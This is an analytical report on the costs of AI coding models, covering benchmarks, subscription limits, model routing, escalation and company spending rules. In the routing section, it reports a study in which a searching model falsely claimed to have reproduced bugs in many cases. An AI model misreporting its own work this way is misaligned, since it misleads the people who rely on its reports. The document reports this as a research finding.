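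Models with similar scores on a general index can also differ much more in how often their finished work matches a professional's. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, 93 per cent of Fable 5's 60, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to web apps, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Opus 4.8 matched or beat the professional on 8.3 per cent of projects, about half of Fable 5's 15.8 per cent.

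### Routine and hard programming

A model's results also vary widely with the difficulty of the task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June, reports that Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest. If each figure is a simple average over tasks, the model scored about 87 per cent on the easiest 50 and 55 per cent on the middle 50. Even the easiest tasks come from real projects with demanding maintainers.

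The value of a better model therefore depends heavily on how hard the task is. On the easiest third of tasks, no model could have beaten Opus 4.8 by more than about 13 points. On the hardest third, a model could have scored up to seven times as high. At its launch in June, however, Fable 5 had a large lead on a different set of professional coding tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) put it at 65.5 per cent and Opus 4.8 at 45.3, with a margin of error of about six points either way.

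Fable's lead is now clearest on very long jobs. On Amazon's test of what it calls ultra-long tasks, Fable 5.2 solved 72.6 per cent, Opus 5.5 60.1, GPT-6 Astra 44.9 and Ergo 20.5. Even if attempts were independent, a developer would need an average of nearly five per success with Ergo, compared with 1.4 with Fable, and each failure might take hours to discover.

Users describe a similar division. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". They left industries such as government and real estate out of their benchmark so that it would measure the work where the best models are most valuable.

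None of these tests measures how much of a company's own programming is routine, because the makers of a benchmark choose the mix of tasks and usually leave out those that every model can do. A team would have to count its own changes. If the invented team that spends ten minutes checking each attempt used one model for all its work, the cheap model would be the better choice when more than about 62 per cent of its accepted changes were routine, and the expensive model would be better below that. Using each model for the work it suits costs less than using either alone, but in that example it saves only 3 per cent compared with the cheap model, and sorting the tasks takes time.

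### How far behind are open-weight models?

Amazon's release includes results for eight open-weight models and five closed ones on seven coding tests. The table gives the best score in each group. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the older closed models, were their labs' leading models on general sale in the spring.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Better of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
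| DeepSWE | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65.2 (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | 20.8 |
| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) | 55.3 |
| Amazon's code quality | 32.1 (Ergo) | 51.6 (Fable 5.2) | 22.4 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 (Ergo) | 69.9 (Fable 5.2) | 31.2 |
| ProgramBench | 24.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 68.8 (Opus 5.5) | 21.7 |
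| Amazon's ultra-long tasks | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) | 7.3 |

The best open-weight model beats both older closed models on every test, though only barely on FrontierSWE. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 on 24 April, when it was new, so open-weight models took at most about seven months to pass it. They remain well behind GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in early September, on five of the seven tests, so the lag on those five is between about three and seven months. On the other two, Kimi K3.1 Pro has already passed Astra.

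Amazon chose the tests, ran many of them itself, and has an interest in showing Ergo near the top. But the largest gaps in the table are unfavourable to Ergo, which makes them easier to believe.

The lag in months is fairly similar across the five tests, but the gap in points ranges from about 20 to more than 50. Closed models got much better at very long tasks between spring and autumn, so a lag of a few months there means a large difference in ability. The same lag hardly matters on DeepSWE, where even GPT-5.5 is within nine points of the leader.

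Tunguz's figures show that the best open-weight model averaged 48 per cent of the leading score on the Intelligence Index over the first thirteen weeks of the series, which began in November 2025, and 71 per cent over the last thirteen. The highest weekly figure was 80 per cent, in late May.

For everyday coding, whether open-weight models are good enough for the programmer may matter more than how far they trail the leaders. Opus 4.8 was good enough for many teams in July, when it had the largest share of spending in Ramp's records. It cost $5 per million input tokens. Ergo costs $1 and beats it on all seven of these tests.

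## How do subscriptions and usage limits steer people between models?

Cost per accepted change matters most to someone who pays by the token. A subscriber's fee covers a limited amount of use in a given period, and another session costs nothing extra until that allowance runs out. Expensive models use up the allowance faster, so choosing Fable leaves less of the week's allowance for work with Opus.

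How much that matters depends on how close the subscriber comes to the limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* confirms that Fable draws on weekly limits faster than other Claude models but doesn't give a rate. Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), a guide from a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, puts the rate at roughly double that of Opus.

Suppose a weekly allowance covers 100 Opus sessions, a Fable session counts as two, and Fable can use at most half the allowance, as on Anthropic's $100 plan. A developer who needs 20 sessions a week can run them all on Fable. One who needs 60 can run 25 on Fable, and one who needs 90 can run only 10. A developer who needs 100 can't use Fable without giving up other work.

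A flat fee pushes light users towards the most capable model and heavy users away from it. The allowance also resets every week, so light users have little reason to limit their use.

### What Claude subscribers get

Claude Pro costs $20 a month and limits usage over five-hour and weekly periods. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100 for five times Pro's usage in both periods. Ultra, the next tier up, offers ten times Pro's weekly usage, and Anthropic waives the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. The waiver helps with long unattended jobs, which can otherwise hit the five-hour limit halfway through.

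Fable 5.2 is available on every paid plan, but on different terms. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly limits on Fable at no extra charge. Pro subscribers pay for every Fable request with prepaid usage credits, charged at Anthropic's list prices. Team plans split in the same way, with Fable included in the $125-a-month premium seat but not in the $25-a-month standard seat.

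Opus 5.5 is Claude Code's default model on every subscription plan, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Model Selection*. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a guide for Claude Code users, confirms that neither Fable 5 nor Fable 5.1 is the default on any plan. When Sonnet 5 was new, Anthropic made that lower-tier model the default for Pro and standard Team seats. Subscribers who never open the model menu now get the model that Anthropic recommends for everyday coding.

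The table shows what one more session costs a programmer in different situations. It uses the session that costs $2.76 on Fable 5.2 and $1.56 on Opus 5.5 at list prices.

| Situation | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Extra cost of Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying by the token | $1.56 | $2.76 | $1.20 |
| Pro, within the limits | $0 | $2.76 | $2.76 |
| Max, within the limits | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Max, Fable's half used up | $0 | $2.76 | $2.76 |
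| Either plan, weekly limit reached | $1.56 | $2.76 | $1.20 |

*Charges in addition to the monthly fee.*

Choosing Fable costs Pro subscribers with allowance to spare an extra $2.76, because their allowance covers the alternative. That is more than twice the extra cost for someone who pays by the token. Max subscribers pay nothing extra until they use up the half of their allowance available for Fable, and then they pay the same $2.76.

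Max costs five times as much as Pro for five times the usage, so upgrading brings no discount on the allowance. For someone who upgrades only to use Fable, Max has to replace at least 29 of these sessions bought with credits each month, or about seven a week, to justify the extra $80. Anthropic also gives Max subscribers $100 a month in API credits for their own software. A developer who would have bought those credits anyway effectively gets the subscription free, though the credits can't pay for extra use of Claude Code.

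Claude Code's design also steers people between models. Its model menu marks Fable with "Requires usage credits" where that applies, and the program can show a consent prompt before it spends them. If a subscriber dismisses the prompt mid-session, Claude Code continues with the default model. In the mode that scripts use, it bills the credits without a prompt. A model picked from the menu stays selected for new sessions unless the user limits the choice to the current one, and subagents that inherit the main session's model switch with it. A Max subscriber who picks Fable for one hard bug can therefore use up the rest of the week's Fable allowance on small fixes without noticing.

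Subscribers can cap their monthly spending on credits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* recommends using Haiku or the latest Sonnet for most tasks to save credits. Anthropic usually recommends Opus, so the sensible choice depends a good deal on whether further usage costs extra.

### How Fable's terms changed

Anthropic changed Fable's subscription terms repeatedly in the six weeks after launch. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that, under the launch terms, subscribers would move to usage credits on 23 June. Fable was off sale by then, so the change had no practical effect, though Claude Fast's timeline still gives 23 June as the date of the move.

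When Fable came back on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly limits on it until 7 July. It then extended the offer twice, the second time to 19 July. Claude Code's weekly limits were also 50 per cent higher than usual in this period. Willison (2026) argued on 12 July that Anthropic should make Fable a permanent part of its plans, because OpenAI was winning users who didn't know how long they would have Fable.

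Six days later Anthropic partly agreed. From 20 July, Max plans and premium Team seats would permanently keep access to Fable for up to half of their limits, while Pro and standard Team seats would move to credits for Fable. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* notes that the bonus on weekly limits ended the same day. If the normal weekly limit is 100 units, a Max subscriber could use 75 units on Fable before 20 July and 50 afterwards, a third less.

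Pro subscribers got a one-time credit of $100, which expired on 17 September. At Fable 5's prices the same session cost $4.80, so the credit covered about 20 of them, or one each working day for a month. Claiming it required a payment method and switched on usage credits for the account, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. Subscribers paid nothing unless they bought more credits, but those who claimed the offer were already set up for metered billing.

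Anthropic kept Fable in its expensive plans after saying that it would remove it. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. The Decoder also thinks competition was the likely cause. According to Tech2, Anthropic gave a different reason for its staged approach, saying that demand was hard to predict and that it was adding computing capacity. Both explanations fit the outcome, since Anthropic kept Fable where removing it would have cost the most per customer and rationed it everywhere else.

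Opus 5 came out four days after Pro subscribers lost Fable, and it became the best model in their plan and the default on Max, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports. For ordinary coding, it was close to a full replacement for Fable. The article lists absence from most plans among users' complaints about Fable.

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 kept the July terms. When 5.1 came out, Notebookcheck reported that Pro subscribers saw it in their model menu with a "New" badge, although using it cost extra. According to Claude Fast, Anthropic let Pro subscribers use half of their weekly limits on Fable until 16 November, a week after 5.2 launched, and gave subscribers whose plans already included Fable between one and three resets of their Fable limit. A free week lets people see what a top-tier model does for them before they decide whether to pay for it.

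### What a $20 fee buys at list price

At list prices, a $20 fee buys seven Fable sessions at $2.76 each, 12 of the same sessions on Opus 5.5, or 25 on Sonnet 5.5. A heavy user could need seven sessions in two days. Five sessions a day for 21 working days come to $290 a month on Fable and $164 on Opus.

The seller's cost to serve a session differs from its list price. If that cost is a share *c* of list price, a fee *F* covers use worth *F* ÷ *c* at list price. If *c* were one half, an invented figure, $20 would cover $40 of use at list price, or 25 Opus sessions a month. A developer who runs five Opus sessions a day would then cost $82 to serve, and the seller would lose $62 on a $20 plan. A light user with $10 of token use at list price would cost $5 and leave the seller $15, so four light users would roughly offset the loss on one heavy user. If Pro included unlimited Fable, the heavy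 user would cost $145, and the seller would need more than eight light users to offset the loss.

At Max's $100 fee, the seller would make $18 on the same Opus developer but still lose $45 on the Fable developer. This is one reason to cap Fable even on an expensive plan. The cap can be loose because many subscribers never come near it.

The plan table gives Anthropic's allowances only as multiples of Pro's, so a subscriber can't work out how many sessions the fee buys. The real gap between fees and list-price use could be larger or smaller than in this example. The seller's cost also depends on its spare capacity. When chips are idle, serving another subscriber costs little more than electricity. Once they are all busy, each subscriber's session replaces one the company could have sold at list price, so the cost of the Fable session rises from perhaps half of $2.76 to nearly all of it. That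 makes Anthropic's explanation for its July terms believable, since a company short of chips would want heavy Fable users to pay by the token even if its subscriptions were profitable on average.

### From flat fees to credits

A flat fee is fairly safe for a seller when people type their own questions, because typing limits how much each person can use. A coding agent removes that limit, since one instruction can start a session of 40 requests and a developer can run several sessions at once. The gap in usage between light and heavy users widens, and the heavy users have the most to gain from staying on the plan.

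Limiting the number of requests doesn't solve this. Cursor's Pro plan once allowed 500 requests. If each instruction counts as one request however much work it takes, 500 agent sessions on Opus would cost $780 at today's list prices, while 500 short questions would cost a few dollars. Developers would also have no reason to choose a cheaper model, because a request would count the same on every model.

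In 2025 Cursor replaced the request count on its Pro plan with rate limits by default and lifted its limits on tool calls. It also introduced Ultra, which offered 20 times Pro's usage for a flat $200 a month. Cursor wrote that heavy users had asked for more predictable pricing than usage-based billing, and that multi-year deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made the larger allowance possible.

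The flat fee covered only a limited amount of model use. A reply in *Clarification on ultra limit*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explains that the $200 bought $400 of model use plus a bonus. If $400 is 20 times Pro's usage, Pro included $20. Because the allowance was in dollars, the choice of model again affected how much work a subscriber could do. At December's list prices, $400 would pay for about 145 of the Fable sessions or 256 of the Opus ones, before any markup.

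GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, uses credits. In *Vibing Drupal*, Rockowitz describes a client project on which he had 10,000 credits a month, worth about $100. Like Cursor's dollar allowance, a credit allowance limits how much one developer can cost the seller. It also passes to the customer the risk that a long session will be expensive, and the customer may learn the cost only afterward.

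Competition limits how far sellers can use subscription limits to steer people between models. In the days after GPT-5.6 Sol's release, OpenAI kept the model in its ChatGPT subscriptions and made the limits more generous. On 12 July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, announced that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit on Codex for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers and resetting everyone's usage. He also promised changes that would make Sol use less of the allowance for the same work. A reset works like a price cut for people who were about to run out, and it costs the seller almost nothing for everyone else. The published price stays the same, so these changes don't show up in comparisons of list prices.

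### What developers say about running out

Individual accounts of hitting a limit can illustrate the choices people face but not how often they face them. The investor Tunguz (2025) wrote in November that he had used up his Claude Code allowance by Monday lunchtime. He had turned up the model's reasoning on a hard problem and, when that failed, switched to Opus, at the time the biggest and most expensive model in the plan.

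Two days later he was still weighing alternatives. He could pay by the token, move to Gemini, Cursor or Codex, buy a second Max subscription, run an open-weight model on his own machine, or write the code himself. Only some of these mean moving to a cheaper model, and two mean paying Anthropic more. He also noted that he would have to adapt his tools and prompts to any other product at his own expense, which made him more willing to pay for Claude. A usage limit can therefore lead some customers to spend more with the seller and others to leave.

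In July 2026, Willison wrote that many people were losing sleep trying to make the most of Fable before Anthropic removed it from their subscriptions. People facing such a deadline use the expensive model for work that doesn't need it, because their allowance for it will soon end. Subscribers therefore probably used more Fable tokens in those weeks than they would have at a normal pace.

Rockowitz, who builds websites with the Drupal publishing system, used up his 10,000 monthly Copilot credits before the month ended. He had spent 2,000 of them, about $20, in one two-hour session trying to fix work that had gone wrong. At that rate, the full allowance would have lasted ten hours. He blames the length of the session and his habit of using a single model for everything.

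Afterwards he had GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna each write a plan for the same small improvement. Luna cost a tenth as much and produced almost the same plan, but it put a database function's parameters in the wrong order, a mistake he says he sometimes makes himself. He now starts with the cheapest model and moves up when it fails. He suggests that people on flat-fee subscriptions learn to do the same in case those subscriptions don't last.

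## How do developers and companies divide work between models?

Rockowitz's rule is to start with the cheapest model and move up after a failure. Some teams instead use one model for everything, have an expensive model write plans for cheaper ones, or let software pick a model for each request. The more elaborate arrangements can save more on model charges, but they add decisions that a person or a program can get wrong.

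### One model for everything

A team that uses one default model for everything saves the time developers would spend choosing. At $100 an hour, ten seconds of a developer's time costs 28 cents. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which each of five models is the best at a different type of task, but only by a negligible margin. Using one of them for every task could then be the better deal, even if it costs two cents more per task.

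Choosing a default model is the harder part. Waldek Mastykarz, a Microsoft developer advocate, recommends looking for the "minimal viable model". A team first decides what the model must get right and how much failure is acceptable. The team then runs several candidates on its own tasks, in its own harness, and picks the cheapest one that meets the requirements.

Microsoft tried this on upgrades to existing software, comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older mid-tier model. In three of the four comparisons below, the harness gave the models extra instructions. Two of these were skills, packaged instructions for a particular kind of job.

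| Upgrade | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Java 8 to 25, no skill | 76%, $1.68 | 93%, $8.59 |
| Java 8 to 25, with a migration skill | 97%, $12.71 | 93%, $67.33 |
| SharePoint Framework to 1.22.0, with an instruction | 98%, $1.03 | 98%, $2.49 |
| SharePoint Framework to 1.22.2, with a skill | 98%, $0.92 | 99%, $5.14 |

*Quality score and cost per run, at GitHub Copilot's prices in September 2026.*

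With extra instructions, Astra cost between 2.4 and 5.6 times as much as Sonnet and never scored more than a point higher. Microsoft ran each setup only five times, so a one-point difference means little.

For Java, the cheapest option is Astra without the skill, at $8.59, if the team needs a score of 90 per cent, and Sonnet with the skill, at $12.71, if it needs 95 per cent. Adding the skill to Astra cost nearly $59 a run and did not change the score. A team that tested only one of the two setups would have chosen the wrong model.

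*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, finds that since June 2024 no model has remained the practical default for longer than about six months. Microsoft advises keeping a small set of representative tasks and rerunning them when models, prices or the harness change.

### Cheap first, expensive after a failure

Under an escalation rule, a cheap model attempts every task and an expensive one takes over when the attempt fails. If a cheap run costs *r*, an expensive run costs *R*, and the cheap model succeeds with probability *p*, the average model cost per task is *r* + (1 − *p*)*R*. This is less than the cost of always using the expensive model when *p* is greater than *r*/*R*. For example, a cheap model at a tenth of the price lowers the model cost if it succeeds more than one time in ten.

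The saving can still be modest. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Their cheap model, GLM-4.7-Flash, has 30 billion parameters, and the fallback, GLM-4.7, has 355 billion. The cheap model solved 62 per cent of the easy tasks, 36 per cent of the medium ones and 2 per cent of the hard ones, or about 43 per cent overall. The researchers then used recordings of both models' runs to calculate what escalation would have cost on the 466 tasks with complete records.

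| Policy | Tasks solved | Computing cost (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 71.2% | 2,585 |
| Small model first, then large | 73.4% | 2,160 |
| Easy and medium tasks to the small model first, hard ones straight to the large | 73.4% | 2,122 |

The small model succeeded on 43 per cent of tasks, but escalation cut the cost by only 16.4 per cent because the small model also used computing time on the tasks it failed. Escalation also about doubled the average time per task, from 42 minutes with the large model alone to 85 minutes, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who is waiting at the screen.

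Zhou and colleagues argue that a time limit can sort tasks between models, because tasks that a small model can solve tend to finish early. But their biggest saving came when the small model had the full two hours allowed for any run. The benchmark's hidden tests did most of the sorting, since the large model took over whenever the small one's work failed them. Retrying every failed task also can't lower the number of tasks solved, as long as the tests catch every failure. Developers have no such tests for a change that nobody has written before.

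When a person has to check the work, escalating from a cheap model to an expensive one saves money only within a narrow range of checking times. In the earlier invented case, where the cheap model's failures cluster in 40 difficult tasks out of 100, trying the cheap model once and then switching costs the least if a check takes between about half a minute and four minutes. If checks are faster, it costs less to keep retrying the cheap model, and if they are slower, it costs less to start with the expensive one.

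### An expensive planner with cheap executors

In this approach, an expensive model reads the request and the relevant code and writes a plan. Cheaper models carry out the steps in separate sessions, and the expensive model or a person reviews the result. Cognition's version, described earlier, nearly halved the cost per task while scoring almost the same.

Individuals also split work this way. Belshaw, who writes the blog *Open Thinkering*, kept a basic Claude subscription for writing requirements documents and moved the coding to cheaper models such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, which he uses through OpenCode and OpenRouter.

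*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measured the extra cost of splitting a job between a planner and an executor by using the same model for both. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair succeeded on 74.8 per cent of office-software tasks, compared with 72.7 per cent for a single agent, but cost 43 per cent more. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the pair did worse than the single agent on tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code.

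Using two models saves money only if the executor's lower price outweighs that extra cost. Suppose the pair's bill would be 43 per cent higher at equal prices and the planner accounts for 30 per cent of the work. The pair then breaks even when the executor costs 57 per cent as much per token as the planner. With Opus planning and Sonnet executing at half the price, the saving would be only about 7 per cent. With Fable planning and Sonnet executing at a quarter of the price, it would be about a third. These figures are rough because they ignore the narrower gap in cache-read prices.

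Changing models mid-session is worse because each model has a separate cache. Suppose a developer switches a 100,000-token session from Fable 5.2 to Sonnet 5.5 for the easy part. Writing the conversation to Sonnet's cache costs 25 cents, which the developer recovers after about six requests of the size in the earlier example. If the developer returns to Fable after its five-minute cache has expired, rewriting the conversation there costs another dollar, and the switch saves money only if Sonnet handled at least about 28 requests. A one-page plan avoids most of this cost, since the model carrying it out can start a new session with the plan alone.

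### Automatic routing

A router is a program that predicts which model will be good enough for each request and sends the request there. It has to judge difficulty before anyone has done the work, which is hard, as Pike's comparison with a junior programmer's "easy" jobs shows. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) explains that two bug reports can look similar when one describes a typo and the other a fault that runs through several modules. Even a skilled reader can't tell which is which without opening the files.

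One router lets the cheap model explore for three turns. A small model trained on past runs then reads what the cheap model has found and estimates whether it will finish the task. If the estimate is low, the expensive model starts again from the original request. The researchers scored routers on a scale where 0 means savings no better than sending a random share of tasks to each model, and 1 means the expensive model's results at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one, this router scored 0.78, about 0.15 higher than the same router without the exploration.

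In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) went further by having a small model explore the code and write a brief of about a page. The brief lists the files that probably matter and includes a test that reproduces the bug. A router then chooses one of four models to do the repair. The team tested the system on 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

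| System | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 158 | $1.274 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 149 | $0.190 |
| Kimi K2.5 with the brief, no router | 159 | $0.227 |
| Brief and router | 159 | $0.230 |

*Out of 266 tasks. The last two rows include the cost of the search.*

The full system matched Opus at less than a fifth of the cost, but the router made no measurable difference. It sent 263 of the 266 tasks to Kimi, the cheapest model in the pool, and sending Kimi every task worked just as well. Most of the saving comes from Kimi, an open-weight model that on its own solved 94 per cent as many tasks as Opus. The brief may account for the ten additional tasks the full system solved, though in a separate comparison on 99 tasks its effect on Kimi was small enough to be due to chance.

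The system also deleted false claims from the brief before the repair began. The searching model reported reproducing the bug in 249 of the 266 cases, but when the researchers replayed those claims, 50 were genuine and 174 were demonstrably false. Son and colleagues restarted the expensive model from scratch for a similar reason, since reading a weaker model's reasoning had been seen to make the stronger one more likely to repeat its mistakes.

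NS and colleagues also replayed published results from three benchmarks, looking for a router that could beat the strongest model by sending each task to whichever model suited it. They found none, because the weaker models mostly solved tasks that the strongest one also solved. On this evidence, routing can save money but will do little for quality.

How much money a very good router could save is still unclear. The third policy in Zhou and colleagues' test used the benchmark's own difficulty labels, which they treat as perfect routing, and it beat plain escalation by only 1.5 points. But the labels record how long a human engineer would need, not whether the small model will succeed, and that model failed nearly two thirds of the medium tasks the policy sent it. A router that could predict those failures would save more. *Triage* (2026) proposes the quality of the existing code as another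 signal, on the theory that cheap models do well on clean code and poorly on messy code.

Pike doubts that outside companies will build better routers than the labs that train the models. Until the labs' own routers are good enough, he expects teams to need a mix of automatic and human routing.

### What companies tell their staff to use

Large companies have mostly used cruder methods than routers. On 24 June 2026, the bank Citi switched off Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its employees, according to internal documents obtained by 404 Media and summarised in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026). Citi recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and writing code, and Sonnet 4.6 for reasoning about a system's architecture. The bank had just moved from a flat subscription to usage-based billing, with one pool of credits for the whole organisation.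 Employees who chose Opus were therefore using shared credits and had no personal reason to economise.

A ban like Citi's lowers the bill at once, but it also stops employees from using the expensive model on hard tasks, where it is most likely to be worth the money. A spending cap lets employees decide which tasks justify the expensive model. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped staff use of AI in the first half of the year, and that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked employees by AI use.

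Cox (2026) reported in October, in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*, that the consulting firm would fund $29 of Claude use per person per month, when some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture replied that it had set no firm limit. Waterschoot (2026) explains in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* that employees can charge use above $29 to a project's budget if they have authorisation. At list prices, $29 pays for about 18 sessions like those in the earlier worked example on Opus 5.5, or 37 on Sonnet 5.5. A consultant who writes code every day would need to start charging a project within the first week.

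Few surveys show how common such rules are. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) questioned 56 experienced developers from a panel run by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Of those with an employer, 30 per cent said the company encouraged AI use, 27 per cent said it allowed AI with minimal restrictions, and 25 per cent said it imposed significant ones. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by more than ten points.

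The same developers most often used ChatGPT (77 per cent), followed by Claude (48 per cent) and GitHub Copilot (46 per cent). In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), 90 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT, 37 per cent Gemini and 28 per cent Claude. Both sets of figures are by product, so they don't distinguish a developer who pays for Opus from one who uses the free version of Claude. This makes them poor evidence about which models people choose for hard work. Anthropic nevertheless leads in the spending records, so many people evidently use ChatGPT without spending much on it.

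### Coinbase and Lindy

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase combines several of these patterns. In June its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company was "experimenting with defaulting to open weight models" such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, according to *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. Armstrong recommends frontier models for planning but considers them overkill for execution. Developers can still pick another model, though he thinks people shouldn't be choosing models at all. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reports that a router considers the task, the price and the potential for caching when choosing a model.

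Armstrong says that these measures cut Coinbase's AI spending nearly in half while token use kept rising. This is the company's own figure, given without a breakdown, and cheaper models may account for only part of the saving because Coinbase also raised its cache hit rate from 5 to 60 per cent. If that rate is a share of input tokens, and a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the average price of input falls by 52 per cent even without a change of models. Earlier in June, in a post quoted by Tunguz, Coinbase made a smaller claim about routing alone, saying that in some cases it had kept costs roughly flat while use grew.

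Lindy, a startup whose AI assistant manages email and calendars, moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek V4. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced the switch in June and told NPR for *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic than on its payroll of over two dozen people.

In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, on Lindy's engineering blog, Škvorc says that most of the company's traffic moved to DeepSeek, mainly from Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and that Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task needs more intelligence. By the company's own count, costs fell by about 90 per cent on the traffic that moved. Lindy was mostly replacing a mid-tier model, and its assistant writes emails rather than code.

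Lindy's method of testing the change also applies to coding. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, did well on replayed tasks but failed with a small group of real users, one of whom said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Scores also varied with the company hosting the model. Lindy therefore moved a small percentage of users first and tracked for several weeks whether they kept using the product. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*, Crivello would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices.

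### Claude Code with other companies' models

Developers can run Claude Code on models other than Claude. It sends its requests, in a format that Anthropic defined, to a web address that the user can change. A gateway that accepts this format can pass the requests to any model. LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* explains how to make models such as GPT-6.1 Sol appear in Claude Code's menu, and OpenRouter's *December Release Spotlight* (2025) announced the same for every model on its marketplace.

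Many OpenRouter customers now divide work between models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude Code* page, 438 models have been used with the harness. In its ranking for one month in late 2026, Opus 5.5 is first with 14.2 trillion tokens, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is second with 8.7 trillion, and GLM 5.3 Flash is third with 6.9 trillion. Six of the top ten models come from companies other than Anthropic, and they account for 57 per cent of the top ten's tokens.

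At the average prices Zhang reports for OpenRouter, the Opus tokens would have cost about $8.4 million and the second-placed DeepSeek model's about $170,000. Even among people who had connected Claude Code to a marketplace, most of the money probably went to Anthropic. OpenRouter's users are more likely than most to compare models, so rival models must have a far smaller share among all Claude Code users.

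Many enterprises have also stayed with Claude Code while looking for ways to contain costs, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. Coinbase built its own coding agent, Forge, which draws on models from several labs through the company's router. Yet *How Firms Like Coinbase Are Building Coding Agents*, a newsletter from The Information, reports that Claude Code remained the most used coding tool among the 2,500 Coinbase engineers who use such tools.

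Loyalty to a harness therefore gives its maker's model sales only limited protection, because a company can keep the program its engineers know and change the model behind it. The company still needs to test the new model, because a harness consists largely of instructions, and Anthropic wrote those in its own harness with Claude in mind. In Microsoft's Java example, adding one skill, which is also a set of instructions, reversed the ranking of two models.

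## How much does demand for a model respond to its price?

A company that can change the model behind its coding tool can react to a price change within a day. Price elasticity measures buyers' reaction as the percentage change in the quantity they buy when the price changes by 1 per cent. A higher price normally lowers sales, so the number is negative, but economists often drop the minus sign. An elasticity of 2 then means a 1 per cent price cut raises use by about 2 per cent.

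If the price elasticity of demand is 1, a price change leaves total spending the same. A seller that cuts its price from $10 to $8 sells 25 per cent more tokens and earns the same revenue. A price cut raises revenue when elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when elasticity is below 1. Economists have estimated elasticities for several groups of AI models since late 2025, but the estimates don't isolate a top-tier model.

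### Who pays for the better model?

The standard account of how people choose between a better product and a cheaper one comes from the economists Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen, who published it in 1978. Buyers agree on which product is better but differ in how much they will pay for quality. A buyer with taste *t* values a product of quality *q* at *t* × *q* dollars, and picks the product that leaves the most value after paying for it. If the top model has quality *Q* and price *P*, and the cheap one has quality *q* and price *p*, the buyer picks the top model when

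*t* > (*P* − *p*) ÷ (*Q* − *q*)

The right-hand side is the price of one extra point of quality. In coding, it makes sense to treat each task as a separate buyer, because the same developer may care a lot about quality when changing a payment system and very little when fixing a typo.

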